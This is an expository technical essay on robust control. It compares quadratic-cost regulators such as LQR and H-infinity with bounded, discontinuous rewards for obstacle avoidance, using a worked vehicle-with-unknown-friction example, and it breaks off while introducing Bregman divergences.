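# Robust Control with Quadratic Costs and with Bounded Rewards: Stabilisation, Obstacle Avoidance and Worst-Case Guarantees

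## The control problem, the worst case and a running example

Control theory is the study of how to steer a system that changes over time, such as a heated room or a car in its lane. A controller measures what the system is doing, picks an input, and repeats this at short intervals. To pick well, it needs a model that predicts how the system will respond, but the model is never quite right. Robust control accounts for this error. The designer specifies every model and outside influence that still seems possible, then looks for the inputs whose worst outcome across these possibilities is best.

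Engineers have used robust control for decades to keep systems stable, but it is less clear how well it handles other tasks, such as avoiding an obstacle. In *Robust-Adaptive Control of Linear Systems*, Leurent, Efimov and Maillard (2020) argued that the existing theory mostly could not express such tasks, and they proposed a method that could. Their motivating problem was path planning for a self-driving car.

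### State, control and disturbance

The state x collects the numbers that describe the system now; for a vehicle these are its position and velocity. The control u is what the controller chooses, for instance a force. The disturbance w is any outside influence that the controller does not choose, like a gust of wind. In a linear system these determine the rate of change of the state by simple weighted sums:

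dx/dt = A(θ)x + Bu + Dw

A, B and D are matrices, or tables of weights, and θ stands for physical constants that the designer does not know exactly. Leurent and colleagues assume that they know B, D and where the unknown constants appear in A. That is a lot of prior knowledge, and they justify it by arguing that industry already relies on physical models. The motion is continuous, but the controller measures and acts at fixed intervals, so xₙ is the state at step n.

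A nominal controller plans with its single best estimate of θ and ignores the error in that estimate. Leurent's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2020), gives the example of a car that merges into a roundabout and earns reward for speed as long as it hits nothing. With a perfect model, the best plan passes very close to the other cars, because leaving more room would mean going slower. A prediction error of less than half a metre then causes a crash. Optimisation pushes the plan close to failure, where small errors do the most harm.

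### Cost, reward and the discounted sum

Control engineers usually minimise a cost, while researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from a numerical score, maximise a reward. The two differ mostly in sign. If a reward R(x) lies between 0 and 1, then 1 − R(x) is a cost in the same range, and minimising it maximises R(x).

Tasks without a fixed end need one more ingredient, since an endless sum of rewards can be infinite. A discount factor γ below 1 multiplies each later step's reward once more:

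R(x₀) + γR(x₁) + γ²R(x₂) + …

If each reward is at most 1, this total cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, the value in the 2020 experiments, the maximum is 10, so the average returns of 13 and 14 that the paper lists for its obstacle task cannot be discounted sums at that γ. Rewards after the first d steps can add at most γᵈ/(1 − γ) to the total. After 22 steps this is less than 1 point out of 10, so a planner that looks a few dozen steps ahead accounts for nearly all of the obtainable reward.

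The total discounted cost, with 1 − R as the cost at each step, is 1/(1 − γ) minus the total discounted reward, so the plan with the lowest cost also has the highest reward. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran, 2025) states this equivalence as a lemma and uses it to switch between the cost and reward formulations.

Subtracting a constant from every reward can change which behaviour is best if the controller can end the run early. Suppose a car earns 0.5 per step, and a crash stops the count. Driving on for ever is worth 5, and crashing after three steps is worth about 1.36. If we subtract 1 from every reward, driving on is worth −5 and crashing about −1.36, so crashing becomes the better choice. This is why highway-env, a driving simulator that Leurent began, forbids negative rewards, according to the Farama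 Foundation's documentation page *Rewards*. The sums in this section run for ever, so negative rewards don't cause this problem here.

### The worst case

The ambiguity set holds all the dynamics and disturbances that the controller must be prepared for. In the 2020 set-up it has two parts: a region C of values for θ that contains the true one with high probability, and known lower and upper bounds on the disturbance at each moment, written W here. The robust value of a sequence of controls u is the lowest total it could earn:

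Vʳ(u) = min over θ in C and w in W of Σ γⁿR(xₙ)

The robust objective is to choose the plan u that maximises Vʳ(u). This means scoring each plan under the friction and gusts that would hurt it most, then picking the plan with the highest score.

The controller first commits to a whole sequence of actions, and the worst-case θ and w are then chosen against that full sequence. A real controller can do better because it can react. Leurent and colleagues recover some of this advantage by replanning each time the controller has carried out the beginning of its plan and measured the new state. In the worst case, the constants θ keep one value for the whole run, whereas w may change from moment to moment.

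The usefulness of the robust value depends on the size of the ambiguity set. The value is not a guarantee if the set leaves out the true dynamics, but if the set is too large, no plan looks acceptable. Leurent asks how a driver overtaking another car could ever be certain that it will not swerve at the last moment. A controller that requires such certainty stays where it is, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

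### A vehicle with unknown friction

The example that runs through most of what follows comes from the 2020 experiments. A vehicle moves in a plane. Its state has four entries, the position (p_x, p_y) and the velocity (v_x, v_y), and its control is a force (u_x, u_y) with each component between −1 and 1. Friction slows it in proportion to its speed, with a different coefficient in each direction:

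dp_x/dt = v_x and dv_x/dt = −θ_x v_x + u_x

dp_y/dt = v_y and dv_y/dt = −θ_y v_y + u_y

The controller observes position and velocity, but θ_x and θ_y are unknown to it. The simulation draws random disturbances between −0.1 and 0.1, and the planner chooses at each step among four constant forces. The paper's main text describes these forces as up, down, left and right, but its appendix lists the four diagonals.

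The two unknown friction coefficients affect the vehicle's direction as well as its speed. Under a steady push of 1 in both directions, the speeds settle at 1/θ_x and 1/θ_y. Suppose each coefficient could be anything from 0.5 to 1. If they are equal, the vehicle ends up travelling at 45 degrees to the x-axis. With θ_x = 0.5 and θ_y = 1 the angle is about 27 degrees, and with the values swapped it is about 63. A nominal controller that assumes equal friction is designed for the 45-degree path alone, which may clear an obstacle. A robust controller has to account for every direction from about 27 to 63 degrees.

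The reward expresses the task in one formula:

R(x) = δ(x)/(1 + ‖x − x_g‖)

Here x_g is the goal state, the double bars denote ordinary distance, and δ(x) is 0 if the vehicle is in collision with an obstacle and 1 otherwise. At the goal the reward is 1. At distance 1 it is one half, at distance 4 it is 0.2, and inside an obstacle it is 0 wherever the goal may be. (Strictly, the distance is between whole states and so includes velocity. The figures here leave that part out.)

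Leurent deliberately leaves a safety margin out of the formula. A penalty for coming too close would need tuning for every situation, and he would rather have the margin emerge from planning against the worst case. The formula gives zero reward for each step in collision but does not forbid collisions, so a plan could accept a brief one if the shortcut gained more reward than the collision lost.

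### Bounded, non-convex, discontinuous

People describe rewards like this one with three adjectives that are easy to confuse but mean different things. None of them alone distinguishes a task that goes beyond holding a system at a target.

The reward R is bounded, meaning that it stays within fixed limits. Here the limits are 0 and 1, because the denominator is never below 1. A quadratic cost grows with the square of the distance from a target, so it has no upper limit.

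A cost is convex if, anywhere on the straight line between any two states, it is no higher than the corresponding weighted average of the costs at the two ends. With the goal at (4, 0) and a round obstacle of radius 0.5 at (2, 0), the points (2, 1) and (2, −1), on either side of the obstacle, both have reward 0.31 and so cost 0.69. The point halfway between them is inside the obstacle and has a higher cost of 1, so the cost is non-convex. In practice, this means that a path can pass the obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of two such paths can run into it.

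The reward is discontinuous because it jumps from 0.29 to 0 at (1.5, 0), on the near edge of that obstacle. The thesis uses the weaker term "non-smooth". Without the obstacle, the reward would still be non-smooth, because it has a sharp peak at the goal, but it would be continuous. It would even be Lipschitz, because it would never change by more than the distance moved. In the recorded talk on their paper, Leurent, Efimov and Maillard point out that the rewards are discontinuous at collision states, which matters because one of their theorems assumes a Lipschitz reward.

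To train robots to follow a path, Cho and colleagues use the reward 1/(1 + e′Me), where e is the difference between the actual state and the reference state, and M is a positive definite matrix that weights the errors. The reward lies between 0 and 1. They wanted it bounded because earlier work had found that bounded rewards make learning numerically more stable. The task is still pure tracking. The reward reaches 1 only when the error is zero, and they prove that if any controller exists that makes the error shrink exponentially, the optimal one drives the error to zero too. A plain squared error has the same target but gives large errors much more weight. With M = 1, cutting an error from 10 to 9 raises the reward by 0.002, and cutting it from 1 to 0 raises it by 0.5. Under a squared error, the first improvement would count 19 times as much as the second.

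That reward is also non-convex, even for a fixed M and with no obstacles. A convex cost that rises somewhere must keep rising at least as steeply in the same direction, so over an unlimited space a bounded cost can be convex only if it is constant. This non-convexity therefore follows from boundedness, and we can infer little about the task from it.

A better guide is the set of states that score at least some given level:

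| Reward or cost | Bounded | Convex as a cost | Continuous | States at or above a given score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic cost x′Qx | no | yes | yes | ellipse around the target |
| 1/(1 + e′Me), M fixed | yes | no | yes | ellipse around the reference |
| 1 within a set radius of the target, 0 outside | yes | no | no | disc around the target |
| Running example | yes | no | no | disc around the goal, minus the obstacle |
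| Running example, with the reward fading to 0 near the obstacle | yes | no | yes | as above, with a wider gap |

The third row has a discontinuous reward for plain stabilisation, and the last row has a continuous reward for avoidance. In both avoidance rows, the set of good states has a piece missing, and the controller must decide which side to go round.

### The claim and its two halves

In their abstract, Leurent and colleagues write that the restriction to quadratic costs "limits applications to stabilisation and tracking tasks only". Stabilisation means bringing the state to a fixed point and keeping it there, and tracking means keeping it near a given reference path. In the introduction they write, more mildly, that quadratic costs are "mostly suited for" tracking. Leurent gives a reason in the thesis, arguing that tasks like obstacle avoidance have no clear equilibrium to return to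 and that the system must keep adapting to what is around it.

The other half concerns robust dynamic programming, which computes the worst-case value of every state by working backwards from the values of its successors. It accepts rewards of any shape. But Leurent and colleagues say in the talk that these techniques apply only to finite state spaces, whereas a vehicle's position and velocity vary continuously. Their method is meant to fill the gap between the two approaches, and requires only that the reward be bounded.

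They acknowledge some earlier work in this area. They cite a 2019 method by Rosolia and Borrelli for worst-case costs of general shape, which assumes known dynamics and, they say, comes without a guarantee. They also mention a family of controllers that keep the state inside a safe region around the origin, often a convex one, by imposing a constraint separate from the cost.

The claim therefore has two parts to test. The first is about what a quadratic cost can express, and it could be true of the cost alone but false of the controllers that engineers build around it. The second is about where robust dynamic programming can be computed, so we need to examine what happens when a grid or an approximation replaces the continuous states. The following cases test both parts, starting with the simplest quadratic-cost setting, where the dynamics are known and the optimal controller has the form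 u = −Kx.

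## Quadratic costs with known dynamics: why the optimal controller returns to a point

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the controller that minimises a quadratic cost when the dynamics are linear and the designer knows them exactly. Time runs in steps here, so the dynamics take the form

xₙ₊₁ = Axₙ + Buₙ

where A and B now describe one whole step and not a rate of change. Each step costs x′Qx + u′Ru, where Q weights the distance from a target at the origin and R weights the control effort. Both matrices are positive definite, which means that the two penalties are positive for every x and u other than zero. The controller minimises the sum of these costs over all future steps, with no discount factor.

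### Deriving the regulator by working backwards

Dynamic programming starts at the last step and works back. Let V(x) be the value function, meaning the lowest total cost still to come from state x, and suppose that from the next step onwards it has the form x′Px for some matrix P. The controller then picks the u that minimises this step's cost plus the value of the state it leads to:

x′Qx + u′Ru + (Ax + Bu)′P(Ax + Bu)

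This expression is quadratic in u, so setting its derivative to zero gives a linear equation with one solution:

u = −Kx, where K = (R + B′PB)⁻¹B′PA

If we put this u back into the expression, we get another quadratic in x, with the matrix

P_new = Q + A′PA − A′PB(R + B′PB)⁻¹B′PA

Going back one step therefore changes the numbers in the matrix but not the form of the value function. Control engineers call this update the Riccati recursion. If the control can influence every motion that would otherwise grow, the matrix converges over a long horizon to a P that the update leaves unchanged. This P gives a single gain K for all time.

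The simplest example has one number x as its state, the dynamics xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + uₙ and a cost of x² + u² at each step. If the remaining cost from the next state is p times its square, the best control is u = −xp/(1 + p), and the remaining cost from the current state is p_new = 1 + p/(1 + p) times x². Working backwards from p = 0 after the last step, this update gives 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, approaching 1.618, the positive solution of p² = p + 1. The gain is then K = 0.618, so each step leaves 0.382 of the error. From x = −5, the state moves to −1.91, −0.73 and −0.28, and the total cost is 1.618 × 25, or about 40.5. Jumping to the target in one step costs 50, and halving the error at every step costs 41.7.

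Random noise hardly changes this. *Beyond Quadratic Costs in LQR* (Hassibi, Hajar and Ghane, 2025) treats the case where zero-mean noise also pushes the state at every step. The expected value of a quadratic splits into a constant and a part that depends on the state, so the noise adds to the cost but does not change K. In the small example, noise of variance 1 adds an average of 1.618 to the cost per step.

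Hassibi and colleagues also explain why quadratic costs still dominate control theory, although machine learning and signal processing moved on to other convex costs some time ago. For a general convex cost, the value function is intractable to compute, and the amount of computation grows polynomially with the length of the horizon, rather than linearly as it does for a quadratic cost. Practitioners who need another cost often settle for optimising only a few steps ahead.

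### Adding a worst-case disturbance

H-infinity control replaces the random noise with any disturbance sequence whose total energy, the sum of w², is finite. For a system that starts at x = 0, the guarantee is

Σ(x² + u²) ≤ σ² Σw² for every such disturbance

and a smaller σ² means a stronger guarantee. Moving everything to one side turns this into a game with payoff Σ(x² + u² − σ²w²). The controller tries to make the payoff small. An imaginary opponent chooses w to make it large, but pays σ² for each unit of energy.

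The example system now moves by xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + uₙ + wₙ, and the controller commits to u before the opponent picks w. Suppose once more that the value of the next state is p times its square. The opponent then maximises p(x + u + w)² − σ²w². As long as σ² is larger than p, the best choice is w = p(x + u)/(σ² − p), and the result is again a quadratic in x + u, with p replaced by the larger number pσ²/(σ² − p). The minimisation over u goes through as before and leads to

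p² = p + σ²/(σ² − 1), with K = p − 1

When σ² is very large, disturbances are penalised so heavily that the opponent uses almost none, and the solution reduces to the LQR. With σ² = 3, the solution is p = 1.823 and K = 0.823. The opponent's best reply to this controller is w = 0.274x, which pushes the state away from the target in proportion to its distance. Even with that push, the state shrinks to 0.451 of its previous value at each step.

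The guarantee cannot be made arbitrarily strong. If p exceeds σ², each unit of disturbance energy adds more to the opponent's payoff than the penalty subtracts, and the payoff has no upper bound. With σ² = 1.9, for instance, the backward recursion gives 1, 1.679, 1.935, passing 1.9 at the third step. The limiting case is σ² = 2, where p = 2 and K = 1, and no controller does better. The control u = −x then cancels the state completely, so each new state equals the latest disturbance, w. Each disturbance therefore adds w² to the cost as error and another w² as control effort, which makes the ratio of cost to disturbance energy exactly 2.

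For other gains between 0 and 1, a long steady push gives the worst ratio. It holds the state at w/K and the control at −w, so the ratio approaches 1 + 1/K². The table compares the three designs.

| Design | Gain K | Error left after one step | Cost from x = 1 without disturbance | Worst ratio of cost to disturbance energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.618 | 38% | 1.618 | 3.618 |
| H-infinity, σ² = 3 | 0.823 | 18% | 1.731 | 2.477 |
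| H-infinity, σ² = 2 | 1 | 0% | 2 | 2 |

With no disturbance, the most cautious controller has a quadratic cost 24% higher than the LQR's. But under a steady push of 0.1, the system moves only 0.10 off target with this controller, compared with 0.16 with the LQR.

The limit of 2 depends on whether the controller or the disturbance moves first. In *Beyond Quadratic Costs*, Hajar, Ghane and Hassibi (2025) let the controller see the current disturbance before it acts. In the example, it could then choose u = −w, which keeps the state at 0 and reduces the ratio to 1. They also call the game "essentially a contrived problem", since its opponent reacts only to the past, whereas the H-infinity guarantee covers every disturbance of finite energy. For quadratic costs, a Riccati recursion determines whether a controller with a given guarantee exists.

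The solution keeps the same form under further complications. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) proves by induction that the value function stays quadratic when random noise and an opponent act together. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, likewise start from the fact that the optimal control is linear in the state both with and without H-infinity robustness. Robustness changes the gain, and therefore how fast the system returns to its target, but the system still returns. Leurent and colleagues accordingly list H-infinity control among the methods for stabilisation around a fixed state or trajectory.

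### Why the state goes to the target

A sum of infinitely many non-negative costs can be finite only if the costs shrink to zero. Because Q is positive definite, x′Qx shrinks to zero only if x does. Every plan with a finite total cost, optimal or not, therefore takes the state to the target. A plan that parks the vehicle somewhere else, or has it patrol between two places, has infinite cost. The designer can relax this requirement slightly by giving no weight to some part of the state, such as the position along a lane, which makes the target a line instead of a point.

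Discounting weakens the argument, because a discounted sum can stay finite while the state grows without bound. For a system that grows by 2% per step without control, with γ = 0.9 and a cost of 0.001x² + u², the optimal controller only slows the growth to about 0.8% per step, because stopping it would give a higher discounted cost. So a discounted quadratic cost doesn't guarantee stabilisation. Discounting doesn't add any new kind of task either, since the optimal control is still −Kx.

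That linearity also restricts the paths the controller can produce. Changing the start from x₀ to −x₀ reverses the sign of every later state, and a start halfway between two others gives a path halfway between theirs. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0), a round obstacle of radius 0.5 is centred at (−2.5, 0), and each coordinate follows the small example. Vehicles that start at (−5, 2) and (−5, −2) pass the obstacle on opposite sides. A vehicle that starts halfway between them, at (−5, 0), follows the average of their paths, which runs along the x-axis and through the obstacle.

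The value function x′Px is shaped like a single bowl. Its only flat point is the target, and the states with a value below any given level form an ellipse around it (an ellipsoid in higher dimensions). The value falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step, so the state always moves to a smaller ellipse. A quadratic function cannot represent an obstacle, because the surface would need at least a ridge behind the obstacle, where passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good.

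### Repulsion only moves the target

A designer might try to build the missing hill by adding a negative quadratic centred on the obstacle. The trouble is that a sum of quadratics is one quadratic. Suppose term i has weight matrix Qᵢ and centre cᵢ. Expanding each (x − cᵢ)′Qᵢ(x − cᵢ) gives a square part, a linear part and a constant, and the sum again has one of each. If the total Q = ΣQᵢ is positive definite, completing the square gives

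Σ(x − cᵢ)′Qᵢ(x − cᵢ) = (x − c)′Q(x − c) + constant, with c = Q⁻¹ΣQᵢcᵢ

There is one bowl, with one target at c, however many attractive and repulsive terms went into it.

With the goal at 0, the obstacle at −2.5 and a repulsion weight of −0.2, the cost along the x-axis is

x² − 0.2(x + 2.5)² = 0.8(x − 0.625)² − 1.5625

The repulsion moves the target from 0 to 0.625 and makes the cost rise less steeply around it. With the same control cost, the gain drops to 0.580. The first step from −5 takes the vehicle to −1.74, straight across the obstacle. Nothing pushes it sideways, because the new target lies on the same axis.

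Stronger repulsion moves the target further away. A weight of −0.5 puts it at 2.5, and a weight of −0.9 puts it at 22.5. At −1 the quadratic terms cancel, leaving a linear cost with no minimum. Below −1 the cost curves downward and is unbounded below, so the vehicle can always lower its cost by going further away.

In the plain LQ problem, with linear dynamics and no constraints, a quadratic cost does limit the controller to stabilisation and tracking, so the first half of the claim holds there. To get past an obstacle while keeping a quadratic cost, engineers add a constraint or use a separate path planner.

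### Continuous feedback and the choice of side

Linear feedback is a special case of continuous feedback, in which a small change in the state causes only a small change in the control. Some of the difficulty with obstacles comes from this continuity, and a better cost function doesn't remove that part of the difficulty.

Suppose a ring of starting points surrounds an obstacle in the plane, and the goal lies outside the ring. A vehicle sets off from each point under the same continuous feedback rule, which depends on the state but not on the time. Neighbouring vehicles stay neighbours, so they always form an unbroken ring. If none of them enters the obstacle, the ring continues to surround it. But if they all reach the goal and stay there, the ring must end up as a tiny loop near the goal, with the obstacle outside it. An unbroken ring cannot do this without crossing the obstacle, so at least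 one vehicle either hits the obstacle or fails to reach the goal and stay there.

Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, conclude that a smooth rule can at best bring all starting points to the goal except a set of measure zero, such as a line in the plane. They cite earlier work for the topological argument, and *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions* (1987) explores these limits for planar regions. Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2021), in *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback*, state more generally that continuous time-invariant feedback always creates extra resting points when obstacles make holes in the free space. They also note that the task is impossible for any controller on a line, because there is no way round the obstacle. The example with the obstacle at −2.5 therefore only makes sense as a path in the plane.

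Rimon and Koditschek show that the best case is achievable. They build what they call a navigation function, a smooth surface over the free space that the robot descends like a ball rolling downhill. For round obstacles that don't overlap, inside a round workspace, it is

φ = d²/(d²ᵏ + β)^(1/k)

Here d is the distance to the goal, and β is a product with one factor for each boundary, which is 0 on that boundary and positive in the free space. The function is therefore 0 at the goal and 1 on every boundary, which makes it a bounded, non-convex cost. The exponent k has to be large enough to remove every local minimum other than the goal, and Rimon and Koditschek prove that such a k exists.

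For the obstacle at (−2.5, 0), with a workspace of radius 10 and k = 3, the surface is flat at two points, the goal and a saddle near (−3.9, 0), just behind the obstacle. The saddle is a local minimum along the x-axis and a local maximum across it. A robot that starts at (−5, 0) moves to the saddle and stops, but one that starts slightly to one side goes around the obstacle.

By contrast, the linear rule dx/dt = −x sends the robot straight to the goal from everywhere. The robot hits the obstacle from every start behind the obstacle within a wedge of about 23 degrees, or 6% of all directions. The navigation function reduces that wedge to a single line segment, and robots on the segment stall instead of crashing. A quadratic cost therefore restricts the controller much more than continuity does. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023)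 restates the known result that a space with round obstacles needs at least one saddle per obstacle, and a quadratic bowl has none.

Later work has extended the method to more obstacle shapes but still doesn't guarantee arrival from every starting point. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, note that known mathematical results guarantee smooth navigation functions on any smooth manifold, so obstacles need not be round. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (2026) claims arrival only from "almost any initial configuration". According to Berkane and colleagues, the method's practical weakness is that nobody knows the right k in advance. The designer has to tune it, and a value that is too small leaves local minima where the robot gets stuck.

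### Discontinuity, noise and memory

A worst-case analysis can't dismiss a set of measure zero just because a vehicle almost never starts exactly on it. Berkane and colleagues cite a result that, under any continuous feedback, arbitrarily small adversarial signals can keep a vehicle away from the target from some starting points.

Without noise, a discontinuous rule fixes this from every starting point by steering the vehicle above the obstacle from one half of the space and below it from the other. But Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that, near the dividing line, a measurement error no larger than ε can keep the vehicle within ε of that line for as long as it remains in the region ahead of the obstacle. Whenever the vehicle moves slightly above the line, the error makes it appear to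 be below, and the rule steers it back down. The vehicle switches back and forth between the two routes, and in some layouts it has to leave that region to avoid a crash.

Their remedy is to give the controller a memory of which route it has chosen. Each route has a function that measures how far the vehicle is from finishing, and the controller changes route only when the current one looks worse than the alternative by a set factor. This delay in switching is called hysteresis. In one of their examples, a robotic arm takes objects to either of two destinations, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). With their settings, an arm heading right along the line between the destinations can't switch until its measured position is about 0.07 to the left of the midpoint, so smaller measurement errors can't make it switch back and forth there.

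Berkane and colleagues apply the same idea to any number of ellipsoidal obstacles that don't overlap. Their controller has three modes. In the first, the control is −k₀x, which has the same form as an LQR with equal gains in every direction. The other two slide the vehicle around the current obstacle towards one of two auxiliary points, keeping a constant distance scaled to the obstacle's proportions. They prove that the vehicle reaches the target from every starting point outside the obstacles and never enters one. The designer can also shrink the zones where avoidance takes over, so that the linear control applies almost everywhere. A stabilising controller therefore needs very little change to avoid obstacles, but it does need a discrete variable for the choice of route, which no quadratic cost provides.

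Their proof is for a point whose velocity the controller sets directly. The running example is harder because the vehicle has momentum. *Explicit Construction of Stabilizing Robust Avoidance Controllers for Linear Systems With Drift* handles linear systems that keep moving without control. It again uses discontinuous inputs and switching, and it keeps the state out of a sphere around each forbidden point. For spherical obstacles and a fully controlled robot, *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control* (2024) also proves safety and arrival at the target from every starting point.

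The planner that Leurent and colleagues use picks from a finite list of actions, so its choice jumps from one action to another as the state changes. This lets it choose between left and right, which an LQR can't do. But a planner that starts over at every step could switch back and forth near the boundary between two choices. Their method holds each control for a fixed interval, which helps somewhat because, as Sanfelice and colleagues note, such sample-and-hold schemes permit some robustness to measurement noise.

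### What quadratic costs do well

For the tasks it can express, LQ control gives an exact solution without a grid or a search. The symmetric matrix P contains 10 distinct numbers for a vehicle with four state variables and 5,050 for a system with 100, which a computer handles easily. A table of values with only ten grid points per variable would need 10,000 entries for the vehicle and 10¹⁰⁰ for the larger system.

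The optimal controller drives the state towards the target because the value function is positive everywhere except at the target and falls by at least x′Qx at every step. Hassibi and colleagues state the corresponding guarantee that the solution of the Riccati equation makes the controlled system, with matrix A − BK, stable. If A and B are correct, an engineer can therefore prove that the controller will stabilise the system before switching it on.

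Tracking needs only a change of coordinates. Let r be a reference path that the system could follow exactly, using the control v. The error e = x − r then obeys eₙ₊₁ = Aeₙ + B(uₙ − vₙ), which is the original problem with e as the state and u − v as the control. The optimal control is therefore u = v − Ke. In the small example, a target that moves by 0.5 per step requires v = 0.5, and the error shrinks by 62% at each step. A controller that leaves out v and aims at the target's current position ends up trailing it by 0.81.

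The reference path can go round an obstacle, but something else has to choose it. In its general form, the method of Leurent and colleagues chooses the path by using the bounded reward to rank possible sequences of high-level actions. Each action selects a low-level controller of the form u = −Kx plus a constant, which can steer towards a subgoal x_g through u = K(x_g − x).

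## Learned regulators and convex costs beyond the quadratic

The regulator u = −Kx needs exact values of A and B, and it minimises a sum of squares. Some controllers instead learn the dynamics while they run, and others replace the squares with different convex penalties. Either change might let a controller perform tasks other than returning to a target.

### Learning the dynamics while controlling

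Suppose the controller in the small example doesn't know the system's constants. The state follows xₙ₊₁ = axₙ + buₙ + wₙ, where w is random noise with variance 1, the true values are a = b = 1, and the cost is still x² + u². The obvious method is to fit a and b to the data, apply the LQR gain for the fitted values, and repeat. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence, and it is the learning version of the nominal controller.

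A certainty-equivalent controller can get stuck on a suboptimal gain. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) explains that under a fixed feedback gain K, the next state depends on the dynamics only through a − bK, so a and b can't be estimated separately from the data. Suppose the true system has a = b = 1, but the current estimates are a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. The best gain for the estimated model is K = 0.5, and the model predicts that each step leaves 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 of the state. The true system also leaves 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Every observation therefore fits the wrong model, and the controller never moves to the better gain of 0.618. Its average cost per step is 1.667 instead of 1.618.

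Regret is the total extra cost over N steps compared with a controller designed using the true dynamics. In the stuck example, regret grows in proportion to N and reaches about 486 after 10,000 steps.

Adding a small random signal to the control solves this, but a signal with variance s² adds roughly s² to the cost of each step. After N steps the squared error of the estimates is about 1/(Ns²). The cost is flat around the best gain, so the extra cost per step from a slightly wrong gain is also about 1/(Ns²). Ignoring constants, the total extra cost over N steps is then Ns² + 1/s², which has a minimum of 2√N at s² = 1/√N. Regret of order √N means the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero, by a factor of ten for every hundredfold increase in N.

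Optimism in the face of uncertainty achieves the same rate without added noise. The controller keeps a confidence set that contains the true a and b with high probability, selects the model in this set with the lowest achievable cost, and applies the optimal gain for that model. It would never select the false model above, which has a predicted cost of 1.667, while the set contains the true model, which has a cost of 1.618. More generally, an optimistic model predicts a cost no higher than the true optimum. The controller loses nothing if the observed cost matches this prediction, and otherwise the data help rule the model out.

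Posterior sampling instead draws a model at random, weighting each model by its probability given the data. Leurent and colleagues report the same √N rate for this method, and *Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Kargin and co-authors. According to Vignola and colleagues, Abbasi-Yadkori and Szepesvári obtained the first √N bound in 2011, using optimism. Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that no method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors on every fully unknown system.

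Vignola and colleagues show that learning can be faster when all models that the data can't distinguish under the optimal control have the same optimal gain K. Certainty equivalence with a short exploration phase then has expected regret of order log²N. Our example meets this condition if we drop u² from the cost. The best control then cancels the state completely, so K = a/b. The data can't distinguish a = b = 1 from a = b = 2 under this control, but both models give K = 1. With the u² term, the example fails the condition.

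The algorithm also needs a gain that already stabilises the true system. It returns permanently to that gain if the state grows too large or the estimates give an unusable controller. Without this fallback, a rare bad estimate could destabilise the system and dominate the expected cost.

### Why optimism is a poor fit when failures are costly

Suppose the confidence set allows any a from 1 to 1.4 and any b from 0.5 to 1. The optimistic choice is a = b = 1, where errors don't grow without control and the control is strongest, so the gain is 0.618. If the truth is a = 1.4 and b = 0.5, the state then grows by 9% per step until new data correct the model. A regret bound counts this growth as a temporary loss, but it may cause a vehicle near an obstacle to crash.

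The optimal gain for a = 1.4 and b = 0.5 is 1.63, and it stabilises every model in the set. However, if the true values are a = b = 1, this gain gives an average cost per step of 6.03 instead of 1.62. Leurent and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off. They argue that neither optimism nor random exploration suits a critical setting, where safety requires the controller to consider pessimistic outcomes. In the running example, an optimistic planner would assume whichever friction coefficients let the vehicle take the most rewarding route past the obstacle.

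Dean and co-authors took a robust approach, which Leurent and colleagues describe as close to their own. The method first injects noise to collect informative data in a separate estimation phase. It then bounds the error of the estimated model and designs a controller for the worst model within that bound. The analysis bounds how much worse this controller performs than the optimal one. *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) extends the approach to regret.

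This handles the danger of optimism, but the cost is still quadratic. Learning changes how the designer chooses K, but the controller still regulates the state to the same target. Constraints on the state make the theory harder. *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) leaves open whether certainty equivalence keeps its √N rate with such constraints.

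### When the noise distribution is uncertain

If the controller measures the state exactly, the LQR gain is the same for every zero-mean noise distribution. With noisy sensors, the controller has to estimate the state, and the best estimate depends on the noise distribution.

In *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control*, Taşkesen, Iancu and colleagues (2025) let an adversary choose the noise distributions from an ambiguity set, which contains the distributions within a given distance of a nominal Gaussian one. The dynamics are known. Their results cover several measures of distance, including the 2-Wasserstein distance (how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, moment-based divergences, entropy-regularised optimal transport and the Fisher divergence. The adversary may choose non-Gaussian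 noise with a non-zero mean, but it can't correlate the noise terms with one another.

A controller that is linear in the measurements is optimal even against this adversary. The worst distribution is Gaussian, with mean zero and a covariance at least as large as the nominal one in every direction. A non-zero mean would not help the adversary, because the controller can anticipate and cancel a constant push.

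If the sensor noise and the disturbance in the small example both have variance 1, the standard state estimator, the Kalman filter, corrects its prediction by 62% of the gap between prediction and measurement. If the worst case doubles only the disturbance's variance, the correction rises to 73%. The control remains −0.618 times the estimated state. Taşkesen and colleagues conclude that a designer who distrusts the noise model can scale up the noise covariance and solve the ordinary problem. In their experiments, the robust controller lost almost nothing when the nominal distribution was correct.

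So robustness to the noise distribution gives a better-tuned regulator. To get a different kind of feedback, the designer has to change the cost.

### Bregman controllers

With a general convex penalty, the value function can take a new shape at every step of the backward recursion. Hassibi and colleagues instead fix the value function as a quadratic and work out which penalties are compatible with it.

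Their main tool is the Bregman divergence. For a convex function q, it measures the gap at y between q and the tangent to q at z:

D(y, z) = q(y) − q(z) − q′(z)(y − z)

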